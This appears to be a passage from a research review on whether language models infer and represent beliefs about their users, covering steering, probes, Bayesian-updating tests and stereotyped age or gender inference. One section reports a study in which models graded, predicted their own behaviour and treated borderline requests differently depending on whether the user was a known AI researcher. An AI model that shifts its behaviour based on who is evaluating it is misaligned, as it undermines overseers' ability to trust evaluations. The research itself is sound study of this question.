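Holmov and colleagues built their method, Belief Self-Distillation, to read and steer with the same 128 numbers. Let $b_a(c)$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the possible values of attribute $a$ when it answers multiple-choice questions about the user of conversation $c$. A matrix $A$ compresses the activation $h(c)$ at the end of the conversation, and a matrix $B$ writes the result into a copy of the model that sees only the question:

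$$v(c) = A\,h(c), \qquad \tilde h = h_{\text{question}} + B\,v(c)$$

If $\hat b_a(c)$ stands for the copy's answers, training adjusts $A$ and $B$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b_a(c)\,\|\,\hat b_a(c)\big)\right]$$

To change the inferred gender from male to female, for example, the researchers take the difference between the average $v$ for the two groups, scale it to length 1 to get $\Delta v$, and add it through $B$:

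$$h' = h + \alpha\, B\, \Delta v$$

The alternatives were a random direction and the difference between the groups' average raw activations, both scaled to the same length. The table shows how often each one changed the model's multiple-choice answer about the targeted attribute.

| Model | Trained vector | Raw activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
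| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The trained vector has a large lead in Llama, but it was both trained and evaluated on the model's multiple-choice answers about the user. The training doesn't require $B$ to write along directions that vary when the model reads an ordinary conversation, so $B$ could have learned to use a dormant pathway. Real conversations do differ on average along the raw difference direction, but in Llama that direction worked little better than a random one.

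Holmov and colleagues could reply that the raw difference contains everything that distinguishes the two groups' conversations, such as their topics, and that their training filters out the irrelevant parts. This is plausible. They also replaced $B$ with a random matrix while keeping the same $\Delta v$, and the trained version did better in 85 of 86 comparisons in Llama, 62 in Qwen3 and 71 in OLMo. So it matters where the vector is written. Finding out whether the model normally uses that location would require measuring how far real users' activations differ along $B\,\Delta v$ and comparing that with the size of the push.

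The push may have been very large. In Llama, the strengths they tried ranged from 0.16 to 1.91 times the typical length of the activation. For each pair of values, they reported the strength that changed the most answers while the model still gave a readable answer at least 85% of the time. They chose the strength for the random directions in the same way, so the comparison between methods is fair, but the 78% describes the most successful push, not the influence of the user model in a normal conversation. Some answers were also easy to change, because conversations were included even if the top option led the second most probable one by only 0.05.

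The steering was also not very specific. In Llama, it changed 37% of answers about other attributes, which is more than the raw direction changed for its own target attribute. Some spillover would be reasonable, because people with higher incomes are also more likely to have gone to university. An experimenter could check whether the spillover follows such correlations or reflects general disruption. Changing the user's inferred intent also affected how readily Llama refused requests, which is the best evidence that the effects go beyond quiz answers.

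The data used to find a direction also matter. Holmov and colleagues trained some probes on users who declared an attribute, for example by saying "I don't have much money" before an unrelated request. In Llama, these probes did little better than chance on natural conversations, with an F1 score of 0.43 against about 0.34. Steering along a direction learned from declarations may therefore reproduce the effect of a user stating an attribute, which may differ from the effect of a model inferring it from hints.

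### Steering towards the stated identity

Neplenbroek and colleagues steered three chat models with directions learned from users' introductions, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old". Their probes had an extra "no information" class for introductions that revealed nothing. The simulated users then asked about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some of them stereotypical. Among users who hadn't stated their race, the Gemma 2 probe classified 98.8% as Asian after conversations about stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations.

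The researchers first tried to correct the models when the user had stated one identity and the topics suggested another, by adding the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations. By the end of the conversation, the stated group was the most probable completion of a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" in more than 77% of cases, and the models mentioned that group more often in their answers.

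Both measures test for the group's name, so a direction that only made the word "female" more likely would improve both. At high strengths, the answers broke down into nothing but the group's name. A stronger belief that the user is a woman should change the model's recommendations, but it shouldn't stop the model from answering the question. So the direction evidently promotes the word itself at high strengths, and this may also explain some of its success at lower strengths.

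When users hadn't stated their identity, the researchers steered towards "no information", which should have made the models more neutral. The stereotyped group became less probable for some attributes, but the models generally mentioned it more often in their advice and stories. This may be because the probe learned to recognise introductions without personal details rather than uncertainty about the user. The stereotyped topics also remained in the conversation, so the models could have drawn on them again. Either way, steering towards "no information" didn't work as a way to remove an assumption about the user.

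### Cues and film recommendations

Yan and colleagues, who weakened demographic cues by removing a direction, also studied what the cues do when nobody intervenes. This helps to address the worry about normal running. For each of 50 scenarios, they compared a conversation containing cues with a matched neutral one and measured the size of the difference between the two activations, relative to the activation for the final question alone:

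$$s = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{cued}} - h_{\text{neutral}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{question}} \rVert}$$

$s$ correlated most strongly with the change in film recommendations for stereotypically Asian cues in Llama-3-8B, at 0.87. Cues associated with white users produced no significant change in any of the five models, and the correlation for those cues was never above 0.34. So the activations vary with the cues in ordinary conversations, by an amount that tracks the effect on recommendations. But $s$ measures only the size of the difference in activations, so it can't show whether that difference comes from an inferred identity or a change of topic.

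Another result suggests that much of the activation difference is specific to the conversation. Yan and colleagues took conversations with two types of cue, such as race and gender, and tried to rebuild each conversation's activation difference from the differences that each type produced alone. The reconstructions averaged 0.65, where 1 is perfect, when those differences came from the same scenario. The average fell to 0.10 when they came from another scenario with the same demographic cues, leaving about 90% of the activation difference's length unexplained.

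If a cue's main effect were to set a shared variable for the user's race, differences from other scenarios should have done much better. Any such variable must account for a fairly small part of the change, though it could still be important. Yan and colleagues removed a direction averaged over scenarios, which keeps mainly what the scenarios share, and this changed the recommendations in some models. Removing the direction was also more effective than telling the model to ignore demographics, by a factor of up to 9.2 in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 percentage points, so the intervention didn't simply damage the models.

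### Tracing a guess about gender

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* approaches the problem from the output. It traces an answer back to the neurons that contributed to it while the model was running normally. The score for each neuron is roughly its activation multiplied by the effect that a small change in it would have on the output:

$$\text{score}(n) = n(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}$$

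Here $n(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt $x$, and $m$ is the total strength of the model's leading candidates for the next token. The method replaces the network's nonlinear operations with linear approximations to make the derivative more reliable.

In the example of the weightlifter whose information box says "Male", the method found neurons that plausibly matter. One neuron, in layer 24 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, had higher scores in every "male" case than in any other case. It contributed 5.2% of the output on average in the "male" cases and 1.0% in the rest. An automatic description links it to gender markers. Another neuron, in layer 25, distinguished the "female" cases nearly as well.

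These scores avoid the problem of artificial pushes, but they are estimates, and the study reports no steering to confirm them for gender. Also, neurons so close to the output may only help write "Male" once the form has asked for a gender. The study found such neurons in its main example, about state capitals, where they push the model to name a capital. If the gender neurons work similarly, they would be inactive when the weightlifter asks for a training plan.

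The study also notes that the model's inferences about users don't sit at a fixed position in the text. Holmov and colleagues and Yan and colleagues take their steering directions from the last position of a conversation or question, so those directions may miss the relevant information if it sits on "heavy weights" several sentences earlier.

### Controls for a convincing steering test

To show that a chatbot uses an estimate of its user's age, an experimenter could start with conversations from real users whose ages are known but never stated in the conversation. She would match older and younger users by topic, take the difference between their average activations, and test it on users and topics not used to find it. She would also choose the layers, positions and strength of the steering in advance. The strength should be no greater than the normal difference between the two groups. Steering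 this weakly might change the replies only slightly, so the test would need many conversations.

Steering along random directions of the same length would test whether any disturbance has the same effect, but, as with erasure, this is a weak control. Directions for formality and for topics typical of an age group, such as gardening or joint pain, would be stronger controls. If the formality direction changed the advice as much as the supposed age direction did, there would be little reason to think the latter represents the user's age.

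To check for a dormant pathway, she could swap the whole activation between matched conversations with an older and a younger user. If swapping the age direction alone had a much larger effect than the full swap, she would need to apply Makelov and colleagues' checks before trusting the result. She should also remove the direction from unsteered conversations, which should make the chatbot's replies to older and younger users more alike if it normally relies on that direction.

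A steering test should measure ordinary advice, and the people or models judging the replies shouldn't know which ones came from a steered model. Filling in an age field or naming an age group doesn't count, because a direction that only promotes the age word would pass that test. The test should also include questions whose answers don't depend on age, such as how many kilometres there are in a mile, and steering towards "older adult" shouldn't change those answers.

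Conversations in which the model's estimate of the user is wrong are especially useful. If a seventy-year-old who writes about video games gets a training plan meant for a teenager, steering towards her real age should produce a more suitable one. Harding's condition for misrepresentation requires this kind of correction. A qualified trainer would have to judge which plan is better without seeing the model's estimate of her age.

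The experimenter also has to test whether a steering direction is specific to the user or also applies to other people mentioned in the conversation. Viégas and Wattenberg asked whether a probe captures the attributes of users or only those of their words, and the same doubt applies to a steering direction. The experimenter could write a prompt in which the user asks for one exercise plan for herself and another for her twenty-year-old nephew. If the direction represents the user's age, steering the model towards "older adult" should make her plan gentler and leave her nephew's unchanged. If both plans become gentler, the direction affects exercise advice in general and doesn't represent the age of the person asking.

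## Whether the attribute behaves like a belief about one person

Even if steering changed only the user's own exercise plan, the model might be following a narrow rule, such as recommending gentle exercise to anyone who writes "my knees". A belief about a person should also shift by the right amount as evidence arrives, affect answers on unrelated subjects, and lead to errors consistent with it when it is wrong.

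### What would make it a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four criteria for treating something inside a language model as a belief that a sentence is true: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A model can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. The criteria apply fairly well to a sentence such as "this user is over sixty".

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but decided against it because reasonableness is hard to test and because true beliefs are what explain a model's success. Requiring truth is awkward for inferences about authors, since any reasonable reader will misjudge the age of a teenager who writes like a retired judge.

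Coherence means that related sentences get consistent answers. In earlier work, the same two philosophers examined probes that could tell true sentences from false ones more than 80% of the time. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. If a model had a coherent belief about a user's age, "I turned sixty last year" and "I left my fifties last year" would change it in the same way. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests coherence by looking for Dutch books, sets of bets that are each fair by the model's own probabilities but together are certain to lose money. A model that gave a probability of 0.6 to both "under forty" and "forty or over" would be vulnerable to one.

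Uniformity means that one decoder works across topics, so a probe for age fitted on conversations about gardening should also work on conversations about tax. The use condition is similar to Harding's use condition. Herrmann and Levinstein see no need for a separate condition on misrepresentation, because anything that can label a sentence as true can also mislabel it.

They leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, partly because researchers had no good way to track such changes with probes. The latent author claim requires an answer, because it holds that the model works out who is writing as the text comes in. Uniformity also isn't quite the unity that a belief about a person needs, because a probe might decode age equally well in every conversation even if age affected only film recommendations.

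### The martingale test

A Bayesian reasoner can't expect its own opinion to move in a particular direction. Take the two types of writer from earlier, who use "colour" with probabilities 0.08 and 0.02, and suppose the first type now has a probability of 0.8. The next word will be "colour" with probability 0.068, which would raise the 0.8 to 0.941. Any other word would lower it slightly, to 0.790. The average is

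$$0.068 \times 0.941 + 0.932 \times 0.790 \approx 0.8$$

A quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value is a martingale. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, by Falck, Wang and Holmes, turns this into a test of a model's predictions for data whose order doesn't matter. After $n$ observations, the prediction for the next item should equal the prediction for an item $k$ steps ahead:

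$$p(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n})$$

To estimate the right-hand side, the researchers let the model generate the items in between and average over many runs. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients in a headache drug trial have reported their results, and a language model fills in the rest. Its average forecast for patient 100 should equal its forecast for patient 51. If the two differ, the model's prediction has shifted in response to data it generated itself.

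Falck and colleagues showed several models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 50 tosses of a biased coin and let them continue. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, more models fell outside that range. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

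Failures on short continuations are stronger evidence against Bayesian behaviour than failures on long ones. Even a model that departs from Bayesian behaviour at only 1% of steps has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, so Falck and colleagues kept their continuations short.

Prose isn't exchangeable, so this version of the test doesn't apply to it. But for any kind of text, an ideal reasoner's probabilities for types of writer are a martingale, meaning that they don't change on average as the text continues, provided the reasoner's own predictions generate the continuation. An experimenter could let a base model continue a blogger's post 500 times and record an age probe's reading at the end of each version. If the average reading shifted systematically towards "older", the probe would not be reading a Bayesian posterior, or would be misreading text that the model wrote.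 An unchanged average would prove little, because a probe that always read 0.8 would also pass.

### Replies to the test

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian and measure how much accuracy they lose as a result. After 256 coin tosses, lightly smoothed predictions from Qwen2.5-7B were only 0.020 bits per toss worse than the ideal ones. With four possible symbols instead of two, the gap was 0.039 bits. Much of the model's sensitivity to order came from how transformers encode position. When the researchers restarted the position numbers at each example, that sensitivity fell about 21-fold. The loss was larger when Qwen2.5-7B answered factual questions from a set of passages. Relying on one order of the passages, instead of averaging over several, made its predictions about 0.15 bits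 per token worse.

Linear probes recovered the running count of each symbol from the model's activations almost perfectly. Copying a small, specially fitted part of the activation from one sequence into another restored 88% of the difference in predictions, while copying a random part restored none. The model therefore seems to use its counts. But the task requires only counts, and a program can keep them without representing a coin.

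Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, so they consider the violations largely temporary. This conclusion may be too generous, because by then the prompt lists the model's own answers, and a model that simply copied the proportions in that list would look just as stable. Kim and colleagues themselves suspect such a feedback loop.

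Evidence from games with hidden information is more relevant to long conversations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares changes in a model's beliefs with the changes that Bayes' theorem requires, using a measure related to the one in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). In early rounds, beliefs read from the activations followed the theorem much better than the beliefs the model stated. Updating got worse as the games went on. If the same holds for user models, a chatbot might update sensibly on a user's first few messages but poorly on later ones.

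### Belief states in transformers trained on a known source

The martingale test looks only at outputs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the beliefs themselves. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models that they had designed, so they could calculate what an ideal observer would believe after every token. If $\eta$ lists the observer's probabilities for the hidden states, and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving from one state to another, the belief after seeing $x$ is

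$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of the sources had three hidden states, so a belief about its current state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner means certainty about one state. The possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream to these beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal, even for sequences not used in the fitting. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the outputs clustered at the centre of the triangle.

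Another source emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The distances between the transformer's representations followed the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95) far better than the differences in next-token predictions (0.31). So the network kept distinctions that affect only later predictions. This source is closer to the case of an author, whose age often may make no difference to the next word but a noticeable difference a paragraph later.

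The researchers found the pattern for this source only when they combined all the layers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the activations partway through a network trained on the three-state source form a different fractal from the one the beliefs form. A probe on a middle layer may therefore be reading an unfinished calculation.

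The experimenter knows the toy source's three states and fixed probabilities, and so can compute the correct posterior and compare it with a probe's reading. No such posterior exists for a human author, because nobody has a list of the states a blogger can be in, and age, schooling, mood and subject all affect the wording together. The blogger's recorded age is a poor substitute. The toy network also had nothing to learn except the hidden states, whereas a model trained on web text could use its capacity to learn thousands of things more useful than the writer's age.

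Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, narrowed this gap. He had Gemma-2-2B write ordinary-looking text while he steered it along one of eight unrelated directions, switching at random about every 20 tokens. He then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone. A probe on the new model identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made and 12.5% for guessing. The probe's output moderately matched the ideal observer's beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.49).

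That is good evidence that a transformer can pick up a hidden influence on natural-looking prose without labels, but it is weaker evidence of inference. Jerpelea also trained a comparison model on text with the same eight directions but a different pattern of switching, and it still reached 52% and an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the original text. Most of the score therefore came from recognising each direction's effect on the wording, and only a small part from having learned how the hidden variable changes over time.

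The evidence is weaker for ordinary models and ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 13 groups of features in Gemma-2-9B with roughly the right shape. Only a few passed a further test of whether position within the shape helps predict anything, and the paper calls the findings preliminary.

### Prompting and steering as changes to one belief

If a model has a single belief about something, evidence in the prompt and steering of the activations should both act on it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this with personas such as "psychopathic". They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether various statements were things it would say, after showing it up to 128 examples of answers that fitted the persona. They treat the examples as evidence and steering as a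 change to the prior. With $N$ examples and steering strength $m$, the log odds that the model answers in character are

$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ is the model's initial bias against the persona. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ measure the effects of steering and the examples, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly the effect of each further example shrinks. Suppose $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples before the persona becomes more likely than not. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds cuts this to 4 examples.

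The formula predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so the model can't simply have become more inclined to say "yes".

This shows that prompting and steering add up as they would if both changed one belief, but it is weaker evidence that the model has such a belief. An S-shaped curve with four fitted constants can describe many systems in which two influences feed into one decision, and the formula fits averages better than single answers. The exponent $\alpha$ also makes each new example count for less than the one before, whereas Bayes' rule would give independent examples equal weight. In addition, the persona is the model's own character, not its user. Still, the same method could test whether a model has a single belief about its user's age. If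 it does, hints about age and steering towards "older adult" should trade off at a fixed rate, which should be the same for questions about exercise and savings.

A follow-up, *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), tracked how happy, sad or frightening a model rated a story after each sentence. Linear probes predicted the ratings from activations computed before the model received any question, and steering shifted the ratings. So the updating extends to free-form prose. But a story's sadness so far is a property of the text, and a model could track it without inferring anything about who wrote it.

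### When a different user takes over

A change of user separates the two possibilities better, because evidence about the previous person should stop counting. A 2025 project, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small chat model. The experimenter trained age probes on 600 of the role-played conversations behind the TalkTuner dashboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote 96 new conversations in which a user from one age group sent two messages and a user from another sent the next three. In half of them, the first user announced the change. For example, a child said his mother was taking over the computer.

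After an announcement, the probe almost always switched to the new age group at once. Without one, it took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group. A simple running total would switch more slowly. If every message carried equally strong evidence, then after two childish messages the total would still favour "child" after one adult message, be tied after two, and favour "adult" only after three.

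The probe's estimate may change quickly because the model inferred that a new person was writing, or because the probe gives most weight to the latest message and so measures how old the current text sounds. The announcements don't help distinguish these explanations, because they tend to state the answer ("this is his mother"). A better comparison would keep the adult message and change only who sends it. If a child pasted in his mother's office memo and asked what it meant, the estimate of the user's age should stay at "child" if it tracks the user.

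The model also made poor use of whatever the probe detected. When the experimenter asked for the user's age group, it answered "child" for most conversations, whatever the true age. It did little better when asked for the random code word assigned to the user's group. Steering towards the correct age improved both results. The improvement on code words is more interesting, because a direction that only promoted the word "adult" would not by itself produce an arbitrary six-character string. Even so, a belief that the model can't report without steering is poorly connected to the rest of its behaviour. This model is small, however, and may not be typical.

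### One identity and four unrelated tasks

Much larger models show what a well-connected representation of a user might look like. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published *User awareness in frontier models*, which tests whether a model's answers to questions unrelated to the user depend on who is asking. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which shows the model the user's e-mail address. They gave it 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented colleagues at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public.

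The model had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chances of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a borderline request. (An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the grading.) Each identity received about 100 items per task. Compared with members of the public, well-known AI figures got:

- 1.4 percentage points less confidence that the model would act as it had said
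- 1.5 points less confidence that it could solve the problem
- grades lower by 0.11 on a ten-point scale

These averages are small but statistically clear, and the effects were much larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for the public. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion, but 14 points more likely to be suspicious of such requests from the linguist Emily Bender.

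Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. In 22 of them, her identity lowered confidence, and the drop was significant in 16. It also lowered grades in 21 or 22 models, depending on how the answer was presented, and 12 or 13 of those drops were significant. When they tested all 280 identities on another model, GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell ranked 45th.

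So one fact about the user affects several answers that have no obvious connection, as unity requires. Explicit reasoning doesn't explain this, because the two Claude models wrote that they recognised the user in only 0.84% of trials, and Askell's effect on confidence was about as large with reasoning switched off. Fame alone doesn't explain it either, since celebrities from other fields hardly changed the model's confidence.

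The results could still come from something less than a belief about a person. An alignment researcher's name may evoke text about AI systems' failings, and in that context a model would express more self-doubt and grade more harshly. The invented colleagues shifted the answers in the same direction but by less, as this account predicts. A useful control would attach the same name to someone other than the user, such as the author of a file in the folder. Suspicion also fell by 11 points with Askell's published e-mail address but by only 3.3 with one the researchers had made up. If the model recognises her from both addresses, a belief about one person should produce similar effects, but each figure has a random error of nearly 3 points, so the difference is only suggestive.

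A bigger limit is that the researchers supplied the identity. In the main experiment, the model received an e-mail address and a memory file with the user's name and profession, so it only had to recall what it knew about that name. The study shows that information about a user can spread widely through a model's behaviour, but not that the model would extract such information from a user's style. The researchers examined the model's answers and not its activations, so the study also can't show whether one internal state produced all four effects. Even the spread doesn't establish that the model has a unified picture of the user, since it may come from leakage between attributes, as in Holmov and colleagues' steering.

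### Mistakes about counter-stereotypical writers

A mistaken belief about a writer should have consequences, as it may have had for the man who was offered dresses. Writers who don't fit the stereotype are the best cases for studying such mistakes.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six models on three handwritten exam answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45. The youngest wrote formally, calling happiness a concept with numerous interpretations, while the oldest mentioned hockey tickets. In the main condition, the models matched the three answers to the three writers, so guessing would get a third of them right. In another condition, they estimated the youngest writer's age without being given options. The table gives percentages.

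| Model | Correct matches | 17-year-old's answer given to an adult | Correct matches after a hint about audience | 17-year-old's age roughly right, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 8 | 100 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 29 | 89 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 50 | 84 | 17 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 81 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25 | 81 | 22 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 90 | 18 | 0 |

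The study ran more than a thousand sessions, but all of them used the same three texts. The percentages therefore measure how reliably each model misreads these answers, not how often models misjudge writers in general. The study did not compare the models with human readers.

The weaker models' mistake doesn't show that they react to formal wording instead of inferring an author, because a good Bayesian would make it too. Suppose answers like the teenager's are four times as common among 28-year-olds as among 17-year-olds. A reader who knows this and starts with even odds between the two ages should give the older one a probability of 0.8. That reader will be right about most people but wrong about nearly every 17-year-old who writes formally.

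The study's evidence of overconfidence is weaker than it looks because the texts were selected to defy expectations, and even a perfectly calibrated reader would be confidently wrong about such texts. The three weakest models reported average confidence of 73% to 88% while matching about as well as chance, but measuring their calibration would require a representative sample of writers. Claude Fable 5's score does suggest that the texts contained evidence the weaker models missed, although its advantage shrank once it could no longer rule out the other two writers.

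How a model responds to further information is more revealing than the mistake itself. A model that reasons about people should treat formality as a weaker sign of age when the prompt reminds it that writers may adapt their style to their audience. With this one-sentence reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 21 points, while the three weakest models didn't change detectably.

Claude Fable 5's score fell from 94% to 69% when the prompt said that the answers came from a community-college biology final. Community-college students are often adults, which would normally be a reason to guess that a writer is older, but exactly one of these three writers was 17 whatever the setting. The label should therefore have mattered only by changing how each of them was likely to write, and students of any age have more reason to be formal when writing for a teacher. The drop looks more like an association between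 "college" and "adult" than like reasoning about these three people, though the study did not test that explanation.

The clearest test is an explicit statement from the writer. In the example, the odds are four to one in favour of the older writer. If people of 17 are a hundred times as likely as people of 28 to write "I'm seventeen", that sentence changes the odds to 25 to one in favour of the younger writer, a probability of 0.96. Yet for several groups, the chat models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested kept to the stereotype after an explicit statement. A Bayesian would do the same in the example only if 28-year-olds claimed to be seventeen at least a quarter as often as seventeen-year-olds do. Nobody estimating a real person's age would assume that, but in a model that adds up the associations of words, a page of stereotyped topics could easily outweigh one plain statement.
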